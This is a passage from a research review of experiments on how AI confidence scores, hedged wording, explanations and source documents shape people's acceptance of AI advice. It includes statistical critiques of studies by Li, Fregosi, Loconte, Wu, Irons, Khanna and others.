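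| Displayed confidence | 10 films | 100 films | 1,000 films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| 80% | 65% | 77% | 80% |
| 90% | 70% | 86% | 90% |

The table gives the standard that the original experiment lacked. The number of films should matter most when confidence is high, and the step from 10 films to 100 should matter much more than the step from 100 to 1,000. Participants who ignore the number of films will give the same answer across each row, while those who give it too little weight will adjust in the right direction but not far enough. The most informative comparison is between a rule with 90% confidence from 10 films and a rule with 80% confidence from 100. The second is the better choice, at 77% against 70%, but anyone who goes by the confidence score alone will pick the first.

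To detect misunderstanding, the researchers would ask participants at the end how many films a given percentage came from and which of two percentages would change more if ten new films were added. Participants who can't answer the first question probably didn't read or remember the count. Those who answer the first but not the second read the count without understanding why it matters. Only those who answer both correctly and still give flat estimates are neglecting something they understand. Another group could read a sentence explaining the value of large samples before they start. If their estimates are closer to the table, ignorance may be part of the cause, although the sentence could also work as a reminder.

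Another group would see only rules that cover 200, 400 or 800 films. At 90% confidence, the correct estimate rises by little more than one percentage point over this range. If coverage affects people's answers between 10 and 1,000 films but not between 200 and 800, the original result may just reflect the counts that participants saw.

Low power is the easiest problem to solve. Judging by the precision of the original experiment, a study would need about 1,500 independent judgments for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.08, and more if each participant judged several rules. The researchers should also decide beforehand how small an effect they would treat as negligible, and report the whole confidence interval. An interval entirely within the negligible range would be evidence that coverage has almost no influence, whereas a *p*-value of 0.361 means only that the experiment did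 not detect an influence.

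## Experiments that vary the confidence of AI advice

People accept wrong advice more readily when it comes with high confidence. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people twenty logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a supposed AI system, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on half the puzzles, whereas participants in a pilot study had solved only about 26% unaided.

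Fregosi and colleagues called the AI's confidence calibrated on the eight puzzles where right advice had a high confidence label or wrong advice had a low one. They called it miscalibrated on the seven puzzles where wrong advice had a high label or right advice had a low one. The other five puzzles had medium labels. After participants saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4).

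To see where the difference came from, the researchers compared how often people responded to the advice in harmful versus helpful ways. In the table below, a value above 1 means harmful responses were more common.

| Label | Rejecting right advice (people who were wrong at first) | Giving up a right answer after wrong advice (people who were right at first) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.53 | 0.46 |
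| Medium | 1.44 | 0.07 |
| Low | 5.96 | 0.14 |

People who started with a wrong answer mostly accepted correct advice when its confidence label was high and mostly rejected it when the label was low. People who started with the right answer usually kept it whatever the label, but they gave it up more often when the wrong advice had a high label. The label therefore mattered most to people who hadn't solved the puzzle, because they had little else to judge the advice by.

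Participants also rated how useful the advice was on a four-point scale. The average was 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low-confidence advice, a gap of 0.61. The gap between calibrated and miscalibrated advice was only 0.12. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the confidence didn't fit the advice, but the accuracy results could also occur if people simply followed high-confidence advice and ignored low-confidence advice. They would then take the right advice and ignore the wrong advice on the calibrated puzzles, and do the reverse on the miscalibrated ones, so their accuracy would improve much more on the calibrated puzzles.

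The size of the effect in this experiment is uncertain because every participant saw the same label on the same puzzle, in the same order, so comparing high and low labels also means comparing different puzzles. For example, participants were least likely to give up a right answer when the wrong advice had a medium label. It is hard to see why medium confidence should be less persuasive than low confidence. A simpler explanation is that the wrong answers on those puzzles looked less convincing.

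### Raising and lowering the average score

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had already investigated the risks of miscalibrated scores in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, with a cleaner design than Fregosi and colleagues used, although the latter write that, to their knowledge, nobody in their field had done so. Li, Yang and colleagues asked 126 people to say whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants made a first guess, saw the AI's answer with a percentage score, and then made a final choice. They did ten photographs for practice and then thirty more, without ever learning which answers were right.

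Li and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the AI. All three were right on 70% of the photographs, but their confidence scores averaged 60% (underconfident), 70% (matching accuracy on average) or 80% (overconfident). Individual scores were up to 15 points above or below each version's average.

Participants adopted the AI's advice 40% of the time when its confidence scores averaged 60%, 57% when they averaged 70%, and 70% when they averaged 80%. Raising the average score by 20 points thus raised the adoption rate by almost 30 points, even though the AI was right equally often.

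The effect may have been so large because people without AI help got about 65% of the photographs right. Someone who knew they were right about 65% of the time would have reason to follow an AI that seemed to be right 70% or 80% of the time, but not one that seemed right 60% of the time. The same change in scores might matter much less if the AI were obviously far better or far worse than the user.

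Participants' accuracy rose by 11.9 points when the AI's confidence scores were calibrated, but by only 6.5 points when they were underconfident and 7.2 points when they were overconfident. Underconfident scores led people to reject correct advice more often, and overconfident scores led them to accept wrong advice more often.

Only 29% of participants with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident, and only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident. The three groups also reported similar trust in the AI's predictions, confidence scores and overall ability, despite large differences in how often they followed its advice.

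### When people know that the scores are wrong

In a second experiment with 126 new participants, Li and colleagues tested whether people discount an AI's scores when they know it is overconfident. Before the practice photographs, participants read a statement that the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also learned after each practice photograph whether the AI had been right, and at the end they saw its overall accuracy.

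This helped people recognise the problem. About three quarters now identified the underconfident and overconfident versions correctly. But they gained little from knowing.

| Average score (AI accuracy 70%) | Adoption, not informed | Adoption, informed | Accuracy gain, not informed | Accuracy gain, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
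| 80% | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

People who knew that the AI was overconfident followed it much less. They accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, and their accuracy gain was not reliably larger than before. People who knew that the AI was underconfident hardly changed how often they followed it, although they should have followed it more because it was better than its scores suggested.

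The example in the warning may have contributed to the first result. It described an AI that showed 90% confidence but was right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the real gap was 10. A participant who took the example literally and subtracted 20 points from the average score of 80% would have arrived at 60%, which is too low. But this can't explain the second result, because the warning about underconfidence also used a 20-point gap, and adding 20 points to the scores would have made people follow the AI too often.

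Li and colleagues offer one explanation for both cases. In the informed groups, people with a miscalibrated AI trusted its predictions less than people with the calibrated one did, although all three versions were equally accurate. They seem to have taken miscalibrated scores as a sign of a bad system. Li and colleagues compare this with human teams, where overconfidence can look like arrogance and underconfidence like a lack of skill.

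Li and colleagues studied informed and uninformed participants in two separate experiments, so they did not randomly assign people to the two groups. They also combined the warning with feedback on every practice answer, so the results can't show which of the two made people more cautious. Someone who watches an AI make three mistakes in ten photographs may lose trust in it without any warning. Still, in this experiment, correctly describing the problem to participants was a poor substitute for showing them accurate scores.

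### Do high scores raise acceptance, or do low scores lower it?

Comparing high and low scores can show that their effects differ, but not whether high scores make advice more acceptable than it would be without a score, low scores make it less acceptable, or both. This matters to designers deciding whether to show a score at all. Researchers need a group that sees the advice without a score to find out, but neither Fregosi and colleagues nor Li and colleagues included one.

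Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested AI advice on breast-cancer diagnosis with and without confidence scores. Twenty-eight healthcare professionals in the United States, most of them radiologists, judged whether ultrasound images showed healthy tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant one. They judged ten images without AI and ten with the AI's diagnosis but no score. In three further sets of ten, the AI also showed a probability for each possible diagnosis, and in the last two sets it marked the suspected tumour too. Rezaeian and colleagues counted a score as high if the most likely diagnosis had a probability of at least 90%, and as low otherwise.

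The table shows how ratings on a five-point scale differed from those for advice without a score.

| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.16 (*p* = 0.023) | +0.10 (*p* = 0.169) |
| Agreement with the AI | −0.19 (*p* = 0.005) | +0.11 (*p* = 0.121) |

Low scores reduced trust and agreement, while high scores made no reliable difference compared with no score. Participants also spent longer on images with low scores. The paper's abstract states that high scores "substantially increased trust", but the results do not support this.

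The results also don't show that low scores have a larger effect than high ones. The *p*-values imply a standard error of about 0.07 for each of the trust estimates. The drop of 0.16 and the rise of 0.10 differ in size by only 0.06, well within the margin of error. Although only the drop is statistically significant, it is not significantly larger than the rise. The same is true of agreement. With only 28 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest positive effect of high scores.

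The design also allows other explanations. The AI computed its scores from the images, so images with low scores were probably harder to read, and doctors may have hesitated over them regardless of the score. Doctors always saw the images without scores before those with scores, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

The abstract also reports that high scores led to overreliance and reduced diagnostic accuracy, but the figures behind this claim don't fit together. The results list a change in performance of −0.087 (*p* = 0.675) for low scores and −0.015 (*p* = 0.020) for high scores. For the much smaller change to be the significant one, its standard error would have to be about thirty times smaller than the other. If the two changes or the two *p*-values were swapped, both standard errors would be about 0.04, as one would expect. But we couldn't then tell whether high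 or low scores went with worse diagnoses, so the study is weak evidence for overreliance.

### The confidence that people assume

If low scores turn out to have more effect than high ones, one reason could be that people assume an AI is confident unless something suggests otherwise. A high score would then add little to what they already believed. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, found evidence of this assumption in most of their seven experiments.

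In the first, 113 people watched another participant and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they estimated the chooser's confidence from 0 to 100 without seeing a confidence score. The researchers generated both choosers' answers and response times in the same way, so the robot was no better or faster than the person. Yet participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46.

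The difference remained when Colombatto and Fleming replaced the robot with a "computer algorithm" that had no picture (57 against 48). It was smaller when participants judged which of two countries had the larger population (63 against 59). In another experiment, participants could revise their choices after seeing advice, and they did so more often when the advice came from an algorithm than from a person. But when the task was to name the emotion on a face, people attributed about the same confidence to both.

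Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people attribute confidence to machines because they expect them to be accurate. To test this, they first showed participants one algorithm that got 79% of its choices right and another that got 54% right. Both algorithms then got about 65% right, but participants still attributed slightly more confidence to the one that had done better before (59 versus 55). Participants therefore inferred confidence from competence. The confidence heuristic assumes that people make the reverse inference, so the two beliefs can support each other.

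People also inferred confidence from the chooser's behaviour. They attributed more confidence to fast choices than to slow ones, and in the first experiment the robot's advantage shrank as they watched more trials. Users will therefore form an impression of an AI's confidence from its speed, its reputation and the kind of task, even if the designer hides its confidence score. However, the experiments used robots and simple algorithms, and people may make different assumptions about a chatbot they use every day.

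### Confidence in words

Chatbots can express doubt in a sentence, so researchers can compare low confidence with no expression of confidence. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, made this comparison with 404 people who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups could read answers from a fictional AI search engine, which answered four of the eight correctly, and a fourth group had no AI. The first group saw answers without hedges. For the second group, half of the AI's answers included a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For the third, half included an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

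Kim and colleagues added hedges to randomly chosen answers, whether or not the answers were right. This avoids the problem with the logic puzzles and the ultrasound images, because some participants saw an answer with a hedge and others saw the same answer without one.

People who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the AI's answers, agreed with them less often, and answered more questions correctly. Lower agreement alone would not explain the improvement, because half of the AI's answers were right and the hedges did not indicate which. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy improved because participants relied less on the wrong answers. Participants could use other sources, so the most likely explanation is that the hedges prompted some of them to check the AI's answers and find the errors.

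Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This doesn't show that first-person hedges work better, which would require a reliable difference between the two groups. The experiment does provide randomised evidence that expressing low confidence in an answer reduces acceptance compared with giving the answer without a hedge. It didn't test phrases such as "I'm certain", so it can't show whether expressing high confidence increases acceptance.

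People can place too much confidence in AI answers that express no uncertainty. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared language models' confidence in their answers, based on the models' internal probabilities, with people's confidence in the same answers after reading the models' explanations. The paper calls the difference the calibration gap. When people read the models' default explanations, they overestimated how accurate the answers were. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did, a difference the paper calls the discrimination gap.

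People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Users may take length as a sign of knowledge, but a language model can explain a wrong answer at length as easily as a right one. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations so that their wording reflected the model's internal confidence, both gaps became smaller. The new wording, which expressed doubt where the model was less confident, gave readers some of the information about reliability that the original explanations had left out.

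### A study in which people seemed to reject confident advice

A study of lie detection appears to contradict these results. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a verdict from an invented AI, shown on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). Participants gave their own judgment on an identical slider. Half were told that the AI was right 89% of the time, and half were told 54%.

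Loconte and colleagues found that people departed further from the accurate AI's verdicts when it was more confident, especially when it accused someone of lying. They had predicted the opposite, and they describe the result as an aversion to highly confident predictions.

The result depends on what "departed" means. Loconte and colleagues converted the sliders to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the AI's value from the participant's. This difference can grow even when people are moving towards the AI. Suppose a participant rates an account at 50 when the AI's value is 45, and at 30 when the AI's value is 5. The more confident accusation has moved the participant 20 points towards "lie", but the distance from the AI has grown from 5 points to 25. In general, if a participant's rating *r* depends on the AI's value *A* as

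*r* = *k* + *wA*

then the difference is

*r* − *A* = *k* − (1 − *w*)*A*

where *w* is the weight the participant gives to the AI and *k* is a constant. At *w* = 0 the participant ignores the AI, and at *w* = 1 every move of the AI's slider produces an equal move of the participant's. For any *w* between 0 and 1, the difference increases as the AI's accusations become more confident. It could shrink only if people's ratings moved further than the AI's did. The prediction that Loconte and colleagues had made was therefore almost impossible to confirm with this measure.

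The paper's supplement gives the average difference at each confidence level. Adding that difference to the midpoint of the AI's range at that level gives an approximate average rating.

| AI's verdict | AI's value | Average rating, 89% accurate AI | Average rating, 54% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, very confident | 5 | 31 | 45 |
| Lie, confident | 15 | 41 | 43 |
| Lie, moderately confident | 25 | 40 | 47 |
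| Lie, poorly confident | 35 | 47 | 51 |
| Lie, indecisive | 45 | 53 | 51 |
| Truth, indecisive | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Truth, poorly confident | 65 | 69 | 65 |
| Truth, moderately confident | 75 | 71 | 64 |
| Truth, confident | 85 | 76 | 72 |
| Truth, very confident | 95 | 80 | 72 |

Greater confidence generally moved people's ratings towards the AI's verdict. When the accurate AI's accusations went from indecisive to very confident, the average rating fell from 53 to 31. When its verdicts of truth did the same, the average rose from 63 to 80. People moved roughly half as far as the AI did, giving its confidence some weight, but too little.

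The weaker AI had much less influence. The average rating fell by only about 6 points when the AI's value fell by 40, from its least to its most confident accusation. People seem, rightly, to discount most of an AI's confidence when they know it is right only 54% of the time.

Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations for what they found. The first is that people overestimate their own ability to detect lies. Participants who thought they were better at it than the AI departed further from its verdicts, with a correlation of 0.34. But they compared themselves with the AI after the task, so their answers may partly reflect how they had just behaved. Overestimating their own ability would also lead people to discount the AI at every level of confidence, so it doesn't explain an aversion to high confidence in particular.

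The second explanation is that people assume others are honest and are reluctant to accuse someone of lying. This fits the finding that people's judgments fell 26 points short of the accurate AI's most confident accusations but only 15 points short of its most confident judgments of truth. The seriousness of a claim can therefore limit how far a confident score moves people. But reluctance to accuse can't explain why people also fell short of the AI's confident judgments of truth, whereas giving the AI only part of the weight it deserved explains both shortfalls.

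Underweighting made participants who had the accurate AI less accurate. The probability that they rated a true account above a false one was 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone. If people routinely move only part of the way towards a good score, a designer might exaggerate it to compensate. In a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, cited by Fregosi and colleagues, making an AI appear more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy. In the experiment with city photographs, however, exaggerated scores reduced the benefit of the advice, and people who learned of the exaggeration lost trust in the AI's predictions as well as its scores.

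### Acceptance is not the same as plausibility

Few researchers have studied these effects directly. Fregosi and colleagues cite five earlier studies of how confidence scores influence whether people accept correct and incorrect advice. Most of the experiments described here also measured what people did with the advice, which may not reflect how plausible they found it.

Someone may accept an answer without finding it convincing. In the puzzle experiment, a participant who was guessing might give their own answer a 26% chance of being right and the AI's answer a 40% chance. Switching would be sensible, although the participant thinks the AI is probably wrong. A high-confidence label could produce many switches by raising participants' estimates for the AI's answer from 20% to 40%, even though they would still consider it unlikely to be right.

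Some of the measures are closer to judgments of plausibility. Participants in the lie-detection study judged directly whether an account was true, and greater AI confidence generally moved their judgments toward the AI's verdict. Kim and colleagues asked people how confident they were in the AI's answers, and first-person hedges lowered that confidence. Both results suggest that expressed confidence affects belief as well as behaviour. But participants in the lie-detection study answered on the same scale as the AI, which should increase its influence according to the compatibility principle. The effect might be weaker if people had to explain in their own words why they believed an account.

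An AI's confidence scores can mislead people who respond to them sensibly. Li and colleagues' uninformed participants had no feedback that could have warned them about the scores, so it was reasonable to take the scores at face value, although doing so turned out badly. Better scores would therefore help even if human judgment had no biases.

The results of these experiments fit the confidence heuristic, but none of the experiments varied the amount of data behind the advice, so they can't show whether people neglect the number of cases behind a score. To separate belief from acceptance, researchers can ask people how likely an answer is before and after they see the AI's confidence, as in the belief-change experiment in the next section.

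## Experiments that offer evidence or explanations beside the confidence

In their fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues found little sign that people ignored source documents once an AI had given its verdict and a confidence percentage. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their judgments and the AI's stated certainty in 31% (they could name more than one reason).

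Warren and colleagues asked each participant to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw an AI's verdict on each claim and its certainty, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong, whether the AI's certainty was high (above 50%) or low. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the certainty, or only a sentence that repeated the verdict and certainty.

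| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Certainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Judgments in which they reported using the documents | 68% | 71% | 65% |
| Right verdicts accepted | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 36% | 39% | 32% |

People who saw an explanation opened fewer documents than those who didn't, but they told right verdicts from wrong ones about as well. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so people may often have needed to open only one document or none.

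Warren and colleagues designed the task to draw attention to the AI. In an early version, they asked whether each claim was true or false, and people in trial sessions read the documents and paid little attention to the AI's output. They then changed the question and added the time limit, but the documents remained the most popular source of information.

The documents were unusually easy to consult because they opened with one click on the same page. Far fewer people opened the sources in earlier studies that put them behind web links. That difference fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

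### Consulting evidence and being moved by it

A person can open a document without reading it, or read it and keep the same opinion. Self-reports of having used it are also imperfect. Warren and colleagues told participants to consider only the information on the screen, so some may have ticked "evidence" because it seemed the proper answer.

To find out whether a document moves people, researchers need to compare their beliefs when it supports the AI's output with their beliefs when it contradicts it. They also need to know how far beliefs should move. Suppose a document is four times as likely to turn up when the AI is wrong as when it is right, and the AI has not already taken it into account. Bayes' rule then divides the odds that the AI is right by four:

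| Score before reading | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| 95% | 19 | 4.75 | 83% |

Someone who starts from an accurate confidence score of 95% should still think the AI is probably right after reading a document that contradicts it. Siding with the AI is therefore not enough to show that they neglected the document. They neglected it if it changed their estimate of the odds by less than it should have.

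Warren and colleagues' results offer indirect evidence that the documents changed participants' beliefs, although the study did not measure beliefs before and after reading. Participants without an explanation accepted 73% of right verdicts and 36% of wrong ones. The AI's certainty could not have helped them tell the two apart, because verdicts at both levels of certainty were equally likely to be wrong. They must have used the documents, their own knowledge or a sense of how likely the claim sounded. Their own knowledge probably explains little of the difference, since they reported fully knowing about a claim only 2.5% of the time. The documents are the most likely explanation, although a comparison group without access to them would have made the evidence stronger.

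Even so, participants accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts, and most had opened all the documents. Reading a source evidently doesn't ensure that people find the error.

Participants also had little chance to judge how trustworthy a source was, because Warren and colleagues had removed the sources' names and asked them to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Several participants complained about the missing names, and some tried to infer reliability from the writing style or the use of statistics. One participant said they would usually side with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen showed whether the sources were respectable. In Tversky's terms, these participants wanted to know the weight of the evidence and had to guess it from how the evidence looked.

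Participants who trusted the AI more reported using the documents less (a correlation of −0.29) and the explanations more (0.26). Low trust may have prompted people to check, as one participant said it did. But the trust questionnaire came at the end, so finding errors in the documents may also have lowered their trust.

### How much the AI's certainty mattered

Participants accepted 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty, a gap of 16 percentage points. The gap in acceptance between right and wrong verdicts was larger, at 38 points.

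People were also more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high (an average of about 5.9 out of 7) than when it was low (about 5.6). Whether the AI was right made less difference (5.8 against 5.7). People's choices in this experiment, however, were more strongly related to whether the AI was right than to how certain it was.

The displayed percentage may not have caused all of the 16-point gap. The model derived its certainty from the same two documents that participants could read, so disagreement between the documents could lower both the model's certainty and a careful reader's confidence, even without a percentage on the screen. The comparison also used only four high-certainty claims and four low-certainty claims.

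The percentages were also hard to interpret. For the windmill claim, the display gave the verdict "False" with 31% certainty. Warren and colleagues based this figure on entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, which here were "true", "false" and "not enough information". The most likely of three answers must have a probability of at least a third, so if the model gave its most likely answer, 31% can't have been the probability that the verdict was right. A reader who took it for that probability would conclude that the claim was probably true. Participants accepted nearly half of all verdicts with certainty below 50%, so evidently many of them didn't read the figure that way.

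### Adding facts and changing the tone

An AI's answer can also contain supporting facts, which a user may find convincing without checking. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied the amount of such detail together with the confidence of the wording. In this preregistered experiment, 304 people in the United States judged twelve factual claims and twelve opinions. They gave their ratings on a slider from 0% (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100% (certainly true, or complete agreement), before and after reading an AI's response.

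Short responses contained one citation and one key fact, while detailed ones contained at least two citations, two key facts and two statistics. Each came in three tones: hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral, and emphatic ("undoubtedly"). A language model rewrote the neutral text in the other two tones, with the aim of keeping the content the same.

Wu and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the AI's position:

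belief shift = *a* × (rating after − rating before)

Here *a* is 1 if the AI supported the statement and −1 if it opposed it. If the AI supported the statement, a person who went from 40% to 55% would score 15, and one who went from 40% to 30% would score −10.

The average shift was 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. In the regression, more detail added 3.7 points to the shift for hedged responses (standard error 1.2). For short responses, a neutral tone added 5.8 points compared with hedging, and an emphatic tone added 3.4. Wu and colleagues also tested whether the effect of tone depended on the amount of detail. They found no reliable interaction, so there is no sign that people paid less attention to tone when they had more facts to consider.

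The neutral responses, which contained neither hedges nor expressions of certainty, provide a comparison that most experiments on confident advice lacked. Hedges reduced the AI's influence, but emphatic wording did not increase it compared with neutral wording and may have reduced it slightly. That would fit the idea that people assume an AI is confident unless something suggests otherwise. This result is about wording, however, and a displayed confidence score of 95% might have a different effect.

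The experiment also shows that an AI's expressed confidence can affect belief even when the AI uses words and participants answer in percentages. Tversky's compatibility principle therefore can't explain the effect of tone.

Detail also made people more likely to change sides, multiplying the odds of crossing the slider's midpoint by about 2.4. A neutral tone multiplied those odds by about 2.1 compared with hedging, but emphatic responses did not differ reliably from hedged ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may make an AI less persuasive, though the lack of a reliable difference from hedging doesn't by itself show that emphatic wording did worse than neutral wording.

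Participants moved away from the AI's position in 23% of trials with hedged responses and in about 18% with either of the other tones. In roughly a tenth of all trials, participants misread which side the AI was on. They moved away from its actual position in three quarters of those trials, so some apparent resistance to the AI was misunderstanding.

Participants could see a citation such as "Encyclopedia Britannica, 2016" but had no document to open, so the findings don't show that they checked the extra facts. The AI's factual answers were always right, so participants improved by moving towards them, and the share on the correct side rose from 63% to 80%. Researchers need to include wrong answers to learn whether detail makes people better at judging answers or only more likely to accept them.

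### Arguments for right and wrong answers

Palta and colleagues measured plausibility directly, without any confidence score. They collected 3,000 ratings of 200 answers to everyday questions, half of them correct. Each rater saw an argument for the answer, an argument against it, or both. The gap between the ratings of correct and incorrect answers indicates how well people could still tell them apart, which matters more here than the individual effects of the one-sided arguments. The table averages the results from the two question sets.

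| Argument shown | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

All three kinds of text reduced the gap between the ratings of correct and incorrect answers by more than a third. Showing both sides lowered the ratings of correct answers by 0.7 points and barely changed those of incorrect answers. A defence can do little to raise the rating of a good answer to an everyday question, but an imaginative objection can lower it a lot. The objections described circumstances in which the answer would be wrong, and raters seem to have judged those circumstances more likely after reading about them.

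The baseline ratings came from an earlier study with different raters, so some of the difference from the first row could reflect who took part. The difference between arguments for and against an answer is more reliable because Palta and colleagues collected those ratings together. They also found almost no relationship between an argument's length and how much ratings changed, although longer explanations did raise people's confidence in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

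### When an explanation takes the place of the source

The raters in that study could check the arguments only against their own experience. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared how well different materials helped people check factual answers, without showing anyone a confidence score. Their 162 participants reviewed fifteen answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, a second could open the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, and a third could open an explanation written by a language model.

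The paper gives the overall share of answers that participants accepted and the share that they judged correctly. From these it is possible to estimate how many errors they caught. If *w* is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, then

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × (1 − 2*w*)

Participants who saw the full article, for example, had an accuracy of 85.7% and an acceptance rate of 71.5%, which implies that they accepted about 26% of the wrong answers (*w*) and rejected about 74%.

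| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Generated explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

People with a generated explanation worked fastest but missed more than half of the errors. Overall accuracy still did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.08), because most answers were right and accepting nearly all of them was a fairly good strategy. If half of the answers had been wrong, the same rates of accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones would have given an accuracy of about 82% with the article or the paragraphs and 69% with the explanation.

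Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which a participant had apparently not used the material, and replaced participants who repeatedly failed to use it, so the missed errors were not due to people ignoring it. The material influenced participants' judgments, often in the wrong direction. Participants with explanations felt as sure of their judgments as the others did.

Participants' trust was not unreasonable, because the instructions said that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the explanations came from the same model that had produced the answers, and Irons and colleagues had asked it to justify them. It usually did, although it sometimes argued against a wrong answer.

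The harm was greatest for answers that summarised a finding or listed several points. For a simple fact, such as the location of a study, the type of material made no reliable difference to accuracy. A reader can easily compare one place name with an explanation, but needs to see much more of the article to judge a summary.

In the fact-checking experiment, by contrast, explanations did not make people accept more wrong verdicts. One likely reason is that those participants could compare each explanation with the documents, whereas Irons and colleagues' third group had no access to the article. For the windmill claim, the explanation of the AI's certainty cited a headline which said that a professor had *not* called windmills a waste of energy, but used a few words from the middle of that headline as support for the claim. Anyone who read the whole headline could see the mistake, and some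 participants reported spotting errors of this kind. However, the two experiments differed in many other ways, and neither randomly varied whether people with an explanation could also see the source.

### Adding percentages to an explanation

A confidence score might make people more careful with explanations, since it can reveal that the AI is unsure. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 257 medical students in China in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. For each of fifteen cases, each student divided 100 percentage points among five possible medicines, before and after receiving advice from GPT-4o. The AI was right in 73% of cases, while the students answered 62% of similar questions correctly in a separate test at the start.

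Khanna and colleagues randomly assigned students to four groups. Two groups saw a single recommendation, and two saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one medicine and 30% for another. In each pair, one group also received the AI's medical reasoning. The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a student gave to the correct medicine, and paid students more for assigning probabilities accurately.

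Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Since the AI was usually right, the net effect was positive:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points

If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would help on average whenever the AI was right more than 44% of the time. But an average gain is little reassurance where mistakes have serious consequences. The explanations did harm when the AI was wrong, which is when a second opinion was most needed, and they also made students more confident in those cases.

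When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points for students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points for those who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues suggest that students may doubt an answer when they see only "70%", and that a fluent explanation removes that doubt.

Alternatively, the second choice may have mattered more than the percentage. When the AI's first choice was wrong, its second may have been right, and students who saw both without explanations had some reason to keep considering the second. An explanation supporting the first choice would remove this advantage. The experiment can't separate the two accounts, because the display with probabilities always included a second medicine. Without explanations, the format hardly affected overall accuracy (67.7% with probabilities and 68.1% with a single recommendation).

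Khanna and colleagues also calculated how reliable the AI would have to be to justify the students' changes of opinion under Bayes' rule. With explanations, students behaved as if the AI were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. The paper treats both figures as over-reliance because the AI's true accuracy was 73%. However, a perfect judge of explanations would trust the AI almost completely when it was right and hardly at all when it was wrong, so a figure above 73% for right advice is not in itself an error. The 79% figure is more worrying because students still trusted bad advice more than the AI's average accuracy justified, even though they could tell good advice from bad to some degree.

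In an exploratory analysis, explanations of correct advice added 9.9 points for less able students who were overconfident, but only 3.6 points for able students who were suitably unsure. When the AI was wrong, its explanations lowered the able students' results by 12.4 points, possibly because these students were more likely to be leaning towards the right answer before they read the explanation.

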